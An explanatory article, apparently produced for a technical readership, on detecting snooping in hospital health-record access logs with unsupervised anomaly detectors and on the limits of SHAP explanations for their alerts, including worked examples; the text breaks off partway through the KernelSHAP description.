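# Explaining machine-learning alerts in health-record access auditing, and the limits of SHAP

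## How hospitals check who has opened a patient's record

Access auditing means checking, after the fact, who opened a patient's record and whether they had a proper reason. Hospitals can do this because electronic health record systems keep an access log of who opened each record, when, and what they did there. An access is improper if the person had no care, operational or other lawful reason for it, and this is commonly called snooping.

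Nobody can read a large hospital's whole access log, so some hospitals use machine-learning software to pick out accesses that look odd. A privacy, compliance or information-governance officer (the reviewer) then decides whether each one deserves an investigation, and a colleague could lose their job as a result. Reviewers often get some help from SHAP, a method that divides the software's score for each access among the facts used to calculate it. How much SHAP helps depends a good deal on what the log contains.

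### Why so many staff can open so many records

Nobody knows in advance which staff will treat a patient, so a hospital can't simply lock each record to those few people and avoid most of the checking. In *Curiosity is not an excuse*, Arnold (2026) points out that a patient can come under someone's care at a moment's notice, and that safe treatment depends on fast access to information. Paul Arnold is chief executive of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, so this argument does not come from hospitals defending their own interests.

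Many people may have a legitimate reason to open one patient's record. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* (Huilgol, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of colorectal surgery in which each professional shared a patient's record with six others on average. Treatment is also only one lawful reason for access. *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for health and care professionals*, from NHS England, the body that leads the health service in England, also allows access for complaints, safety investigations, legal action, mortality reviews, clinical audit, teaching and operational support. NHS England added examples of lawful access to this guidance in August 2026. *Doctors given new guidance on how to lawfully access health records* (Pye, 2026) reports that the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, had asked for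 clarifications. A doctor who opens a former patient's record for a mortality review has no appointment with that patient, so in the log the access looks much like snooping.

Hospitals place some limits on which records staff can open. NHS England's *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for IG professionals* (IG is information governance) describes role-based access, which confines people to the records their job needs, and "break-glass" controls. These interrupt someone who tries to open a very sensitive record, or one outside their team's care, and typically require them to enter a reason before continuing. Beyond these limits, hospitals let staff open records and check afterwards, because wrongly denying access can delay emergency treatment and improper access at least leaves a trace. However, checking that trace later can't undo the exposure of a patient's private information.

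### What a log entry contains

Huilgol and colleagues report that the system automatically records the viewer, the patient record, the time and the action. In an invented example, an entry might show that account "jpatel3" opened the medication list of patient 558120 at 02:14 on 9 March. The system records every interaction this way, so one nurse's shift produces many entries.

Those four fields don't include the reason for the access, so they can't distinguish a nurse who took over the patient's care from one who opened the record because they recognised the name. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to look for a care link, which is a recorded connection between the staff member and the patient, such as an appointment, an order or a referral. Care links are stored elsewhere in the hospital's systems, and some legitimate reasons for access, such as a phone call from another ward asking for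 advice, may leave no link.

The fields that are present also need care. The Royal College of Nursing (RCN) tells its members that a log can show which *account* opened a record. This may not identify the person, since someone may have used a computer that a colleague left logged in. Timings can also be wrong before they reach any model. Huilgol and colleagues warn that a log can overstate the time a doctor spends in a record if the doctor leaves the session open while seeing a patient, and understate it if the doctor has several windows open at once.

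### Whose records staff open improperly

Snoopers mostly open the records of people they know or public figures. Staff treated at the hospital where they work are at particular risk from their colleagues. NHS England's warning signs include access to the record of a relative, colleague, neighbour, or person who is well known locally or nationally. They also include people opening their own record, and staff with no child-specific role opening children's records.

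Cases involving patients in the news have drawn more attention to unauthorized record access in Britain. SC Media's *NHS staff warned of jail time for unauthorized patient data access* (2026) reports that 11 staff lost their jobs and 14 received warnings for opening records related to the Nottingham knife attacks. It also describes an investigation at a Cambridgeshire hospital, where about 40 staff had opened the record of a seriously injured child. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS Warns Staff Over Unauthorized Access to Patient Data*, the ICO formally cautioned a former healthcare worker who had tried to access and sell the Princess of Wales's medical records.

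These cases are probably a poor guide to ordinary snooping. After a widely reported crime, a hospital knows which record to check, but it has no such prompt when a clerk looks up an ex-husband's new partner. Arnold calls improper access rare, which is very likely true as a share of all accesses, but nobody has the figures to prove it. The National Data Guardian, England's official adviser on patient confidentiality, reports in *The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026) that the true scale remains unknown because detection is so often reactive.

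### How hospitals find it

The oldest method is to wait for a patient to complain, for example after noticing that a neighbour on the hospital staff knows too much about them. *New NHS guidance on unlawfully accessing patient records*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, explains that patients in the UK can make a subject access request to learn who has opened their record. A complaint gives the reviewer a name and a suspicion to start from, but this method misses improper access that patients never suspect.

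With a watch list, the hospital picks patients who are likely to attract curiosity, such as a footballer or a member of its own staff, and checks everyone who opens their records. This works well if somebody adds the patient to the list in time.

Hospitals can check more accesses with fixed rules. A rule is an explicit condition, such as "staff member and patient share a surname" or "nobody had used this record for over a year", and the software flags every access that meets it. Some modern record systems can do this as the access happens. But many of the most useful rules need data from outside the access log. To find out that two people are neighbours or relatives, a hospital has to link the log to staff addresses or personnel files. Matching surnames is easier but works badly, because it misses relatives with different surnames and flags unrelated people who share one. NHS England acknowledges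 that some alerts need extra administration and links to other systems.

A hospital can also check a random sample of accesses by hand, but a small sample is unlikely to catch anyone if improper access is rare. If one access in 10,000 is improper and a reviewer checks 500, the chance of finding no improper access is 0.9999 to the power of 500, or about 95%. Random checks may still deter staff, and they are the only one of these methods that gives a fair estimate of how common snooping is, if the sample is large enough. Because there are so many accesses each day, NHS England recommends concentrating manual audits on higher-risk records and common warning signs instead.

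Two of NHS England's flags suggest a use for machine learning, although its guidance does not mention the technique. They concern an "unusually high number" of accesses, by one person or to one record, compared with usual patterns of use. Applying them requires working out what is usual, which depends on the job. Opening a hundred records in a day may be normal for a triage nurse in an emergency department but very odd for a dietitian. Machine learning could learn such differences from the log and detect strange combinations that nobody thought to write a rule for.

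In American hospitals, a privacy or compliance officer generally checks who has opened a patient's record. NHS England allows team managers, system administrators, security staff or information-governance teams to do this. It adds that staff who work closely with a team are often best placed to notice unusual activity. These staff know the rota and who was covering for whom, but they are also the people most likely to be friends with the person under suspicion, or to have fallen out with them.

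### The duty to keep a log and the duty to read it

In the United States, both duties come from the Security Rule, made under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and enforced by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The first, audit controls (45 CFR 164.312(b)), requires healthcare organisations and their contractors to have "hardware, software, and/or procedural mechanisms" that record and examine activity in systems holding electronic health information, as restated in HHS's *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter* (2017). The second, information system activity review (45 CFR 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D)), requires them to review records such as audit logs and access reports regularly, so a hospital that stores its logs but never reviews them breaks the rule.

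Neither provision prescribes a method for checking access, so a hospital can comply by having a diligent officer review spreadsheets or by using a neural network. Stanford University's *HIPAA Security* policy on audit controls repeats the federal wording about hardware, software and procedures almost exactly, and allows logging to be either "automated or procedural".

HHS proposed a large revision of the Security Rule on 6 January 2025, and it is still only a proposal. The law firm McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) records that the government has moved the projected date from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a "long-term action". Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) cautions that such projections can change. Among other changes, the revision would abolish the distinction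 between "required" and "addressable" specifications, as Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* notes. An organisation can currently meet an addressable specification in another way if it has good grounds. Activity review is already a required specification, so this change would make little difference to it. The renumbering may cause more confusion. Section 164.312(b) now contains the audit-controls duty, but in the proposed text it becomes the encryption standard, as the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) shows, so the audit-controls duty would have to move elsewhere.

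In the UK, the equivalent duties come from the UK GDPR, the Data Protection Act 2018 and NHS England's guidance. The two laws set general requirements for security and accountability, which the guidance applies to records. Under the guidance, an electronic system must show who has accessed a record, and an organisation without automatic monitoring should have a process for checking access reports by hand at regular intervals. The frequency and method of these checks depend on the level of risk.

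On 12 November 2026, Arnold wrote on the regulator's behalf to more than 200 of the most senior health service leaders across the UK, asking for their personal assurance that their safeguards work. According to the ICO's *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026), they must confirm that they control who can see records, make sure all staff know the rules, and act promptly when something goes wrong. They must also confirm that they are "using effective monitoring and audit systems" to identify records that staff may have viewed inappropriately. Leaders who have not reviewed all this within the past six months are expected to do so within three months.

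According to the same announcement, the ICO received and assessed over 300 reports of unauthorised access from health organisations between 1 January and mid-October 2026, not counting those still awaiting assessment. It has prosecuted 16 healthcare staff over the last decade. Reports far outnumber prosecutions, but a report is an organisation's notice of a breach, not proof of a crime, and employers can deal with a case through discipline. It is also hard to infer a trend from the reports. Health Business' *Information Commissioner responds to patient record snooping concerns* cites a *Health Service Journal* investigation that counted more than 1,400 since 2019, or somewhat under 200 a year. If the two counts are comparable, 2026 is well above average, which could mean more snooping or just more people looking for it after a year of headlines.

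The ICO demands "effective" monitoring. A hospital that buys monitoring software can easily show that it produces alerts, but showing that they are the right alerts is much harder when nobody knows how much snooping there is to find.

### What a machine-learning alert consists of

When a complaint or a fixed rule leads to a check, the reviewer knows the reason, such as the patient's complaint or a surname shared by the patient and the employee. When a machine-learning model flags an access, the reviewer doesn't have that reason, and most of the field's terms concern attempts to explain these alerts.

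An *unsupervised detector* is a model that learns what is usual from unlabelled data, here log entries that nobody has marked as proper or improper, and scores departures from it. The *anomaly score* is a number for how unusual each case is. An *alert* is an access, a session or a user that the detector flags for review, for instance because the score is above a cut-off the hospital chose. If a nurse on the surgical ward opens a maternity patient's record at 02:14, having already opened far more records than usual that night, the detector might well give this a high score. It would do the same if the nurse were covering for a sick colleague in maternity, because the score measures only how unusual the access is. A receptionist who looks up a neighbour at eleven in the morning, in the middle of fifty routine look-ups, may not score highly.

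A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. The most common type in this field is a *feature attribution*, which assigns each input feature a share of the output. Features are the facts about a case that go into the detector, such as the hour, the ward and the number of records opened. SHAP produces feature attributions. For the nurse, it might attribute most of the score to the ward mismatch, some to the number of records opened, and very little to the hour.

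*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what the detector computes. An attribution that ranks the ward first is unfaithful if the ward hardly affects the detector's calculation. It may still be convincing, because "wrong ward, middle of the night" sounds like snooping however the detector reached its score. Even a perfectly faithful attribution describes only the detector's calculation, so it can't show what the nurse was doing in that record.

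A reviewer who sees this alert has to work out why it was raised, whether there was a reason for the access, and what to do next. The first question is about the detector, and it is the one SHAP addresses. To answer the second, the reviewer needs the rota, the care links and perhaps a word with the ward manager. One line of research, explanation-based auditing, starts with this second question and searches the hospital's data for a reason. The reviewer can then close the alert, make further inquiries or open a formal investigation. NHS England's *Preventing unlawful access to patient records*, a July 2026 letter to hospital chiefs, sets out what staff who had no legitimate reason can face after an investigation: disciplinary action, dismissal, referral to a professional regulator, and criminal prosecution.

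## How an unsupervised detector turns access logs into alerts

Before an algorithm can score the surgical nurse's access to a maternity patient's record, someone has to turn the access log into numbers. They decide what counts as one case, which facts about it to measure, and how high a score must be before a reviewer sees it. These decisions strongly affect who gets flagged for review.

### Grouping the rows

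One row of a log means little by itself. *Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery* (Eberhard, Apathy and Johnson, 2026) describes an emergency physician who opens a scan result at 07:42, six minutes after a stroke alert. Even if the row also gives the physician's role and workstation, a reader needs the surrounding rows to infer that this was part of an urgent stroke assessment.

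Developers therefore often group rows before scoring them. A case can be a session (everything one user did in one patient's record at one sitting), all the activity of one user, or all the activity around one patient. If the case is a session, the reviewer can ask about a particular visit, such as the nurse's at 02:14. If it is a user, the alert identifies a member of staff, and the reviewer has to find out which of several thousand accesses made them look odd. Grouping by user is better at catching someone who snoops every week than at catching isolated snooping, which it tends to hide because one improper look-up barely changes the averages for a year of ordinary work.

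### Choosing the features

Each case then needs a set of features. These are common choices:

| Feature | What the software works out | An innocent reason for an odd value |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | Time of day of the access | Night shift, or notes written up late |
| Role and department | Whether the user's job and ward fit the patient's | Covering for a sick colleague |
| Volume | How many records the user opened that day | Triage, or a clinical audit |
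| Repeat access | How often the user returned to the same record | Waiting for a test result |
| Days since discharge | Time since the patient left hospital | A complaint or mortality review |
| Care link | Whether an appointment, order or referral connects the two | Advice given over the phone |

The care link takes the most work because it requires joining the log to several other systems. Other features need less data but more judgement. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) simulates logs for hospitals and clinics that share records. Hoang counts repeat access over a rolling 24 hours and treats an access more than 14 days after discharge as suspicious, a cut-off that reflects a judgement about what snooping looks like.

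Most algorithms accept only numbers, so log entries have to be converted, which can have odd effects. Each department usually becomes its own yes/no column. If the hour is a plain number from 0 to 23, accesses at 23:50 and 00:10 are at opposite ends of the scale, although they are 20 minutes apart.

### Why there are so few labels

A hospital could train a supervised classifier to tell proper accesses from improper ones if it had thousands of labelled examples, but few hospitals are likely to have that many. *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) used 34.1 million accesses from two Boston hospitals over six months of 2009. Security experts had labelled 1,504 of them, or about one in 23,000. To label a case, an officer might have to make several phone calls, interview the suspect's supervisor and search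 separate record systems. Officers could generally examine no more than a few hundred cases per review period.

The existing labels can also be skewed. Officers tended to label conspicuous cases, and in the Boston data they picked out suspicious users and then sampled those users' accesses. As a result, every labelled user had either only violations or none. A model given the users' identities could have looked almost perfect by memorising which users had violations, so Menon and colleagues removed the identities before training.

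An unsupervised detector doesn't need labels. It learns from the access log itself, which every hospital has in abundance, and it could in principle flag a kind of snooping that no officer has ever caught. Without labels, however, the hospital can't calculate how often the detector is wrong. *Securing electronic health records against insider threats*, a supervised study of a UK hospital's data, could report 99% accuracy because its data came with labels. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, reviewed 18 earlier studies and recommend training on both malicious and non-malicious examples. But they tested this on simulated logs, which are easy to label because the researchers decide which accesses are malicious.

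### Isolation Forest

Most earlier methods built a profile of normal cases and looked for departures from it. Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, proposed cutting the data up at random instead and counting how many cuts it takes to leave each case on its own. Odd cases tend to need fewer. *RIFT* (2026), a recent paper on anomaly detection, sets out the procedure, which runs like this for an access log:

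1. Draw a small random sample of cases. Weka's *IsolationForest*, a version in a free machine-learning toolkit, takes 256 by default.
2. Pick one feature at random, such as the number of records opened that night.
3. Pick a random value between the lowest and highest in the sample, and split the cases into those below it and those above it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 within each group until every case is alone, the remaining cases are identical, or the tree reaches a depth limit.
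5. Build many such trees from fresh samples (100 by default in Weka), then pass each case through all of them and count the splits it meets.

Suppose the nurse opened 140 records and everyone else in the sample opened between 5 and 40. When a tree first splits on this feature, it picks a random value between 5 and 140. About three times in four, that value is above 40, and the single split separates the nurse from everyone else. Isolating a colleague who opened 22 records usually takes many more splits.

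The score is:

s(x, n) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n))

Here x is the case and n is the number of cases in each tree's sample. The path length, h(x), is the number of splits that x passes through in one tree, and E[h(x)] is its average over all the trees. (Where the depth limit stops a branch early, the software adds an estimate of the splits still to come.) The last term, c(n), is the average path length to expect in a random tree of n cases. Dividing by it makes scores from different sample sizes comparable. *Improved Anomaly Detection by Using the Attention-Based Isolation Forest* (2022) gives the formula:

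c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

H(i) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, which is roughly ln(i) + 0.577. With 256 cases per tree, c(n) is about 10.24. If the nurse's session takes 5 splits on average, its score is 2^(−5/10.24), or 0.71. A session that takes 10.24 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44.

The score is not a probability, so 0.71 doesn't mean a 71% chance of snooping. Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proves that the method is effective at detecting "geometrically isolated points", meaning cases that lie far from the others when plotted by their features. Whether such cases are worth a reviewer's time depends on the features. *Extended Isolation Forest* (2018) traces a bias in the scores to the method's use of only one feature per cut, and proposes a different kind of cut.

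A reviewer can name every feature that goes into an Isolation Forest, but its score averages over 100 random trees, so no single split explains an alert.

### Local outlier factor and the Liverpool study

Local outlier factor (LOF) compares each case with its nearest neighbours, which suits a hospital with many kinds of job. A dietitian who opens 40 records in a day could be far outside the range for other dietitians but well within the range for the hospital as a whole.

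Boddy, Hurst and colleagues (2019), in *Density-Based Outlier Detection for Safeguarding Electronic Patient Record Systems*, calculate it from the k nearest neighbours of each case p, with k set to 5. The reachability distance from p to a neighbour o is the actual distance between them or the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour, whichever is larger. Two formulas then give the score:

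density(p) = k / (sum of p's reachability distances to its k neighbours)

LOF(p) = (average density of p's neighbours) / density(p)

A LOF of about 1 means that p's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours'. A LOF of 3 means that the neighbours' surroundings are on average three times as dense as p's.

Boddy and colleagues applied this to a real log of 1,007,727 rows from a specialist hospital in Liverpool, covering 18 months from February 2016. Each row gave the time, device, user, patient and task, how many seconds the record was on screen, and the patient's latest admission and discharge dates. The detector used only some of these fields. For each user, patient and device, the researchers calculated summary statistics of the viewing times, such as the mean, the median and the 95th percentile. They also counted how often each user, patient and device appeared in the log, but kept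 this count only for patients. They then ran LOF on all 45 pairs of ten features, averaged the scores, and treated any average above 2 as anomalous.

This produced the "144 anomalous behaviours" reported in the abstract, which are 10 of the 1,515 users, 122 of the 72,878 patients and 12 of the 2,270 devices. Each represents up to 18 months of activity, rather than a single access out of a million. Boddy and colleagues also tried scoring the tasks, but the log joined all the tasks in one visit into a single string, so about 100 real tasks appeared as 13,722. They concluded that those scores weren't informative.

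The highest-scoring user, number 685, had an LOF of 4.36. A privacy officer would learn from this score that the user's viewing times follow an unusual pattern. A habit of walking away from an open record might be enough to cause it. Because the data had no labels, the study can't establish how many of the ten users had done anything improper. Boddy and colleagues leave that to future work, in which analysts would investigate the flagged cases and label them.

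This kind of manual checking is feasible. *Misuse of ‘Break-the-Glass’ Policies in Hospitals* describes a method that sorted more than 60,000 unlabelled transactions at a large university medical centre into plausible and questionable ones. Hospital staff and outside experts then cross-checked the results by hand.

### Autoencoders and a test on synthetic logs

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each case into a few numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the original from them. These numbers can't hold every detail, so training makes the network better at rebuilding common patterns than rare ones. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, typically the sum of squared differences between the original features and the rebuilt ones.

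In an invented example where every feature runs from 0 to 1, the nurse's session has a ward mismatch of 1, which the network rebuilds as 0.2, and a volume of 0.9, which it rebuilds as 0.3. Its value for the hour is off by 0.1. The squared errors are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.01, which add up to a score of 1.01. A *variational* autoencoder compresses each case into a set of means and spreads, and rebuilds it from a random draw.

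Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, tested a variational autoencoder on an entirely synthetic log. They generated 2,000 entries for 50 fictitious users, each with a time, role, department, action and number of records accessed. They then expanded the log to 10,500 entries, mainly by shifting times by up to ten minutes and record counts by up to three. The anomalies were mostly accesses in an unusual department or to an abnormally large number of records. On 2,000 test accesses, the detector caught 106 of 113 anomalies and wrongly flagged 9 of 1,887 normal accesses. Its precision (the share of alerts that were right) was 92%, and its recall (the share of anomalies caught) was 94%. The paper's Isolation Forest had a precision of 82% and a recall of 80%.

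These figures show that the detector is good at finding unusual departments and volumes, but not that it finds snooping. The researchers made certain accesses unusual and then measured whether the detector could pick them out. Someone who looks up an ex-husband during an ordinary shift would count as normal in this dataset. Some test records could also be near-copies of training records because of how the researchers expanded the data, which would make normal accesses easier to rebuild. The paper also gives two different values, 0.996 and 0.97, for the AUROC, the chance that a random anomaly outscores a random normal case.

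Hoang's and Yeng and colleagues' detection results also rest on simulated logs. The Liverpool, Boston and break-the-glass studies used real ones.

An autoencoder's inputs, like those of Isolation Forest, have names that a reviewer would recognise. Its middle layer compresses them into unnamed numbers, none of which is guaranteed to represent a concept such as "wrong ward".

### Collaborative filtering and sequence models

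Collaborative filtering, best known for recommending films, learns hidden characteristics of viewers and films from past ratings and uses them to predict how a viewer will rate a new film. Menon and colleagues apply the method to staff and patients, but they train on labelled violations, so their model is supervised. Its score combines named features, such as whether the two people share a surname, with hidden numbers for the user and the patient. On the Boston labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.992, against 0.969 for a standard classifier that used only the named features. A reviewer can't tell directly what the hidden numbers represent, but the researchers recovered some of their meaning with a heat map of predicted risk for groups of users and patients. Predicted risk was high, for example, when staff who opened more than 200 records a day viewed the records of patients who had been dead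 for over a year.

A sequence model treats a series of events like the words of a sentence. *EHR-BERT* (2024) hides events in a health record, predicts them from the events on either side, and flags sequences that depart from the patterns it has learned. Hoang presents it as a way to identify abnormal access, but the *EHR-BERT* abstract is about clinical events and faults in health IT systems that could harm patients, so it isn't evidence about snooping. *Autoregressive Language Models For Estimating the Entropy of Epic EHR Audit Logs* (2023) applies similar models to access logs to measure how unpredictable a series of actions is, as an indicator of how complex a clinician's work is. This measure could also serve as an anomaly score, but it would give a reviewer very few features to cite. The software could show that opening the medication list was improbable at that moment, but it would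 have no separate figure for volume or ward mismatch, because the prediction depends on the whole preceding sequence.

### Setting the threshold

Boddy and colleagues set the alert threshold at a LOF of 2. Hoang set the Isolation Forest's threshold to match the known share of anomalies, which was possible only because Hoang had planted them. Iqbal and colleagues used the 95th percentile of reconstruction errors in training. On data similar to the training data, this threshold flags about one access in 20, however much snooping there is. It happened to suit their test, in which nearly 6% of accesses were anomalies. In a real hospital, the choice of threshold depends largely on how many alerts staff can review.

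Suppose staff make 100,000 accesses in a week, of which 10 are improper. If the detector catches 80% of the improper accesses and flags 1% of the proper ones, reviewers have about 1,008 alerts to check that week, of which 8 are improper accesses.

| | Improper | Proper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accesses | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |
| Alerts | 8 | about 1,000 | about 1,008 |

Fewer than one alert in 100 identifies an improper access. That is still about 80 times better than picking accesses at random, which would find an improper one only once in 10,000 tries. But at 15 minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 250 hours a week, nearly all of it spent investigating staff who had done nothing wrong. Eberhard and colleagues want any use of audit-log models for discipline to be treated as high-risk, with its own justification and oversight.

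If Iqbal and colleagues' better detector kept its error rates in this invented hospital, only 9 of its roughly 486 alerts would be right. Its precision would fall from 92% to about 2%, only because improper access is much rarer there than anomalies were in the test. Raising the threshold would remove many false alerts but also miss the improper accesses that look most ordinary.

### Unusual is not the same as improper

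The hypothetical detector catches 80% of improper accesses only because the example assumes that snooping usually looks odd, and much of it probably doesn't. A nurse on a day shift might, out of curiosity, open the record of a colleague who is a patient on the same ward, between two routine tasks. The hour, role, department and volume would all be normal, and so would the care link if the hospital counts being on the same ward as one. Proper access can also look odd. A float nurse, who fills in on whichever ward is short of staff, might open records in a different department every shift, often at night and before anyone has recorded a care link. Nearly every feature would be unusual, even though every access may be proper.

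Legitimate work also has odd timing. In Healthcare IT News' *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*, Daniel Fabbri of Vanderbilt University gives the example of a doctor who writes a note 24 hours after seeing the patient. Fabbri argues that the industry should look at the context of an access instead of counting accesses. He also founded Maize Analytics, which sells access-auditing software, but the example is still a good one. These scores also don't distinguish between suspicious and harmless ways of being unusual. A doctor who opens far fewer records than anyone else can be as easy to isolate as one who opens far more.

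If a form of snooping is common enough, the detector may learn to treat it as normal. Menon and colleagues report that one institution ran an education campaign after an earlier study of the Boston data, and that some staff hadn't known that hospital policy forbade opening relatives' records. If many staff open relatives' records, the detector learns from a log that includes those accesses and will tend to give them low scores.

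Adding a care-link feature helps, because a missing link is some evidence that there was no reason for the access. But an Isolation Forest picks that feature no more often than it picks the hour of access. And if a hospital's pharmacists seldom have recorded links to the patients whose drugs they check, a missing link is normal for pharmacists and won't by itself make a snooping one stand out.

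## How SHAP divides an alert's score among its features

SHAP explains the difference between one alert's score and an average score. Suppose a ward clerk opens a patient's record at 03:20 and the detector gives this access an anomaly score of 0.74, while the average for a set of ordinary accesses is 0.40. SHAP divides the difference of 0.34 among the detector's input features.

SHAP divides an alert's score among its features using a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out what a group of players earn together when some contribute more than others. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treated a model's features as the players and its output as the earnings, as a few researchers had done before them. They also brought six explanation methods into one framework, which they named SHAP.

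### What it means for a feature to be absent

Working out what a player contributes requires knowing what the others would earn without them. For a detector, the equivalent is the value function v(S), the expected score when only the features in the set S are known. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, write it in roughly this form:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

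Here f is the detector, x_S contains the alert's own values for the features in S, X_rest contains values taken from elsewhere for the other features, and E means the average.

Most models can't calculate a score with some inputs blank, so the software usually fills in the other features with values from reference data, a set of other accesses. The clerk's alert has three features: N (night access), L (no care link) and V (many records opened). To find v(N), the software keeps the clerk's value for N, copies the values for L and V from a reference access, and scores the combination. It repeats this with every other reference access and averages the scores. The SHAP software's documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 reference accesses.

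A feature is therefore "absent" when its value comes from other people's accesses. This is different from an absent care link, which means the clerk has no care link to the patient. When L is absent from S, most of the hybrids may well have a care link, because most ordinary accesses do. The shares depend on which accesses the hospital uses as reference data.

### The formula, and one alert worked in full

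The share of feature i, written φ_i, is:

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, d is the total number of features, and |S| is the number in S. The second bracket is the change in the expected score when feature i joins the features in S. The first bracket weights that change by the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when features join one at a time in a random order. A feature's share is therefore its average effect on the expected score over all possible orders.

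These are the invented values for the clerk's alert:

| Known features | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| N | 0.50 |
| L | 0.45 |
| V | 0.42 |
| N and L | 0.70 |
| N and V | 0.52 |
| L and V | 0.47 |
| N, L and V | 0.74 |

Three features can join in six orders. In the order N, L, V, the expected score rises from 0.40 to 0.50, then to 0.70, then to 0.74, so N adds 0.10, L adds 0.20 and V adds 0.04. The other orders work the same way:

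| Order | N adds | L adds | V adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, L, V | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| N, V, L | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| L, N, V | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| L, V, N | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| V, N, L | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| V, L, N | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| **Average** | **0.182** | **0.132** | **0.027** |

A reviewer would typically see the bottom row as three bars. Before rounding, they sum to exactly 0.34.

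Shapley values always add up to the difference between the alert's score and the average score, a property called efficiency (Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy). This holds for any detector, good or bad, so bars that add up correctly are no evidence that the alert is worth investigating. Symmetry means that two features get equal shares if adding either one to any combination of the other features makes the same difference. Under the null-player property, a feature that never changes the expected score gets a share of zero. For example, if the detector did not use the patient's age, swapping in other patients' ages would not change the score, and age would get no bar.

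Lundberg and Lee also use a property called consistency, which requires that a feature's share not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. They prove that, once v(S) is fixed, only Shapley values satisfy consistency, local accuracy and missingness, which gives no share to a feature missing from the original input. This is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to other ways of dividing a score, but it doesn't show which reference data to use or whether dividing the score is the best way to help a reviewer.

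### What the three bars leave out

In the clerk's alert, night access (N) alone adds 0.10 to the score and the missing care link (L) alone adds 0.05, but together they add 0.30, twice the sum of their separate effects. SHAP splits the extra 0.15 evenly between them, so the chart shows only a longer bar for each.

A different detector could produce the same chart even if its features had no joint effect. It would start at 0.40 and add 0.182 for night access, 0.132 for a missing care link and 0.027 for volume, whatever the other features were.

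The difference matters when a reviewer checks the alert. Suppose the clerk did have a care link, but someone recorded it late. A reviewer who treats the bars as amounts that can simply be subtracted would take 0.132 off 0.74 and expect a corrected score of about 0.61. But v(N and V) is 0.52, and the corrected score will be close to that if nearly all the reference accesses have a care link. With a cut-off of 0.60, the reviewer would wrongly conclude that the access still deserved an alert.

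*Explaining Outliers using Isolation Forest and Shapley Interactions* (Visser, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) tested this weakness with two synthetic datasets. In one, either of two features alone was enough to reveal the outliers. In the other, each value was common by itself and only the combination was unusual, as might happen in a hospital where many staff work nights and many lack care links, but few fit both descriptions. SHAP gave the two features similar importance in both datasets.

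Their remedy is to give pairs of features a share of their own. The joint effect of features i and j, when the features in S are already known, is:

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

For N and L this is 0.70 − 0.50 − 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.15 when nothing else is known, and 0.17 when V is known. The average is 0.16. The 0.34 then divides as follows:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| N and L together | 0.160 |
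| N by itself | 0.097 |
| L by itself | 0.047 |
| V by itself | 0.017 |
| N and V together | 0.010 |
| L and V together | 0.010 |

The combination now receives the largest share of the score. In the synthetic test, the pair's share was positive when only the combination was unusual and negative when either feature alone would have been enough. Visser and colleagues also tested the method on measurements of glass samples, for which earlier researchers had identified the chemical elements that distinguish one type of glass. Shapley interactions identified those elements with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for ordinary SHAP.

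The SHAP software can calculate shares for pairs of features in tree models. It reports them in a grid that splits each pair's effect between two cells, so the joint effect of N and L would appear as 0.08 in each. The number of pairs also grows quickly. Ten features make 45 pairs, which is a lot for someone with a queue of alerts to read.

Hoang found a similar combination in simulated access logs. The two features that interacted most strongly in the Isolation Forest's scores were off-hours access and a mismatch between the patient's usual provider and the one opening the record. This is weak evidence about snooping, because Hoang had planted anomalies of both kinds. The explanations also describe a detector that caught only about 23% of the planted anomalies in the smaller dataset.

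### How the software calculates the shares

Three features have eight combinations, but ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million, and each needs averaging over the reference data. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, avoids most of this work by sampling. It needs only a detector that returns a number for any set of inputs, so it can explain a local outlier factor or an autoencoder as well as an Isolation Forest. The procedure is:

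1. Choose a sample of feature combinations.
2. Estimate v(S) for each, by filling in the absent features from reference data and averaging the detector's scores.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts v(S) from which features are present. Its coefficients are the shares.

The regression gives each combination this weight, where C(d, |S|) is the number of combinations of that size:

weight(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

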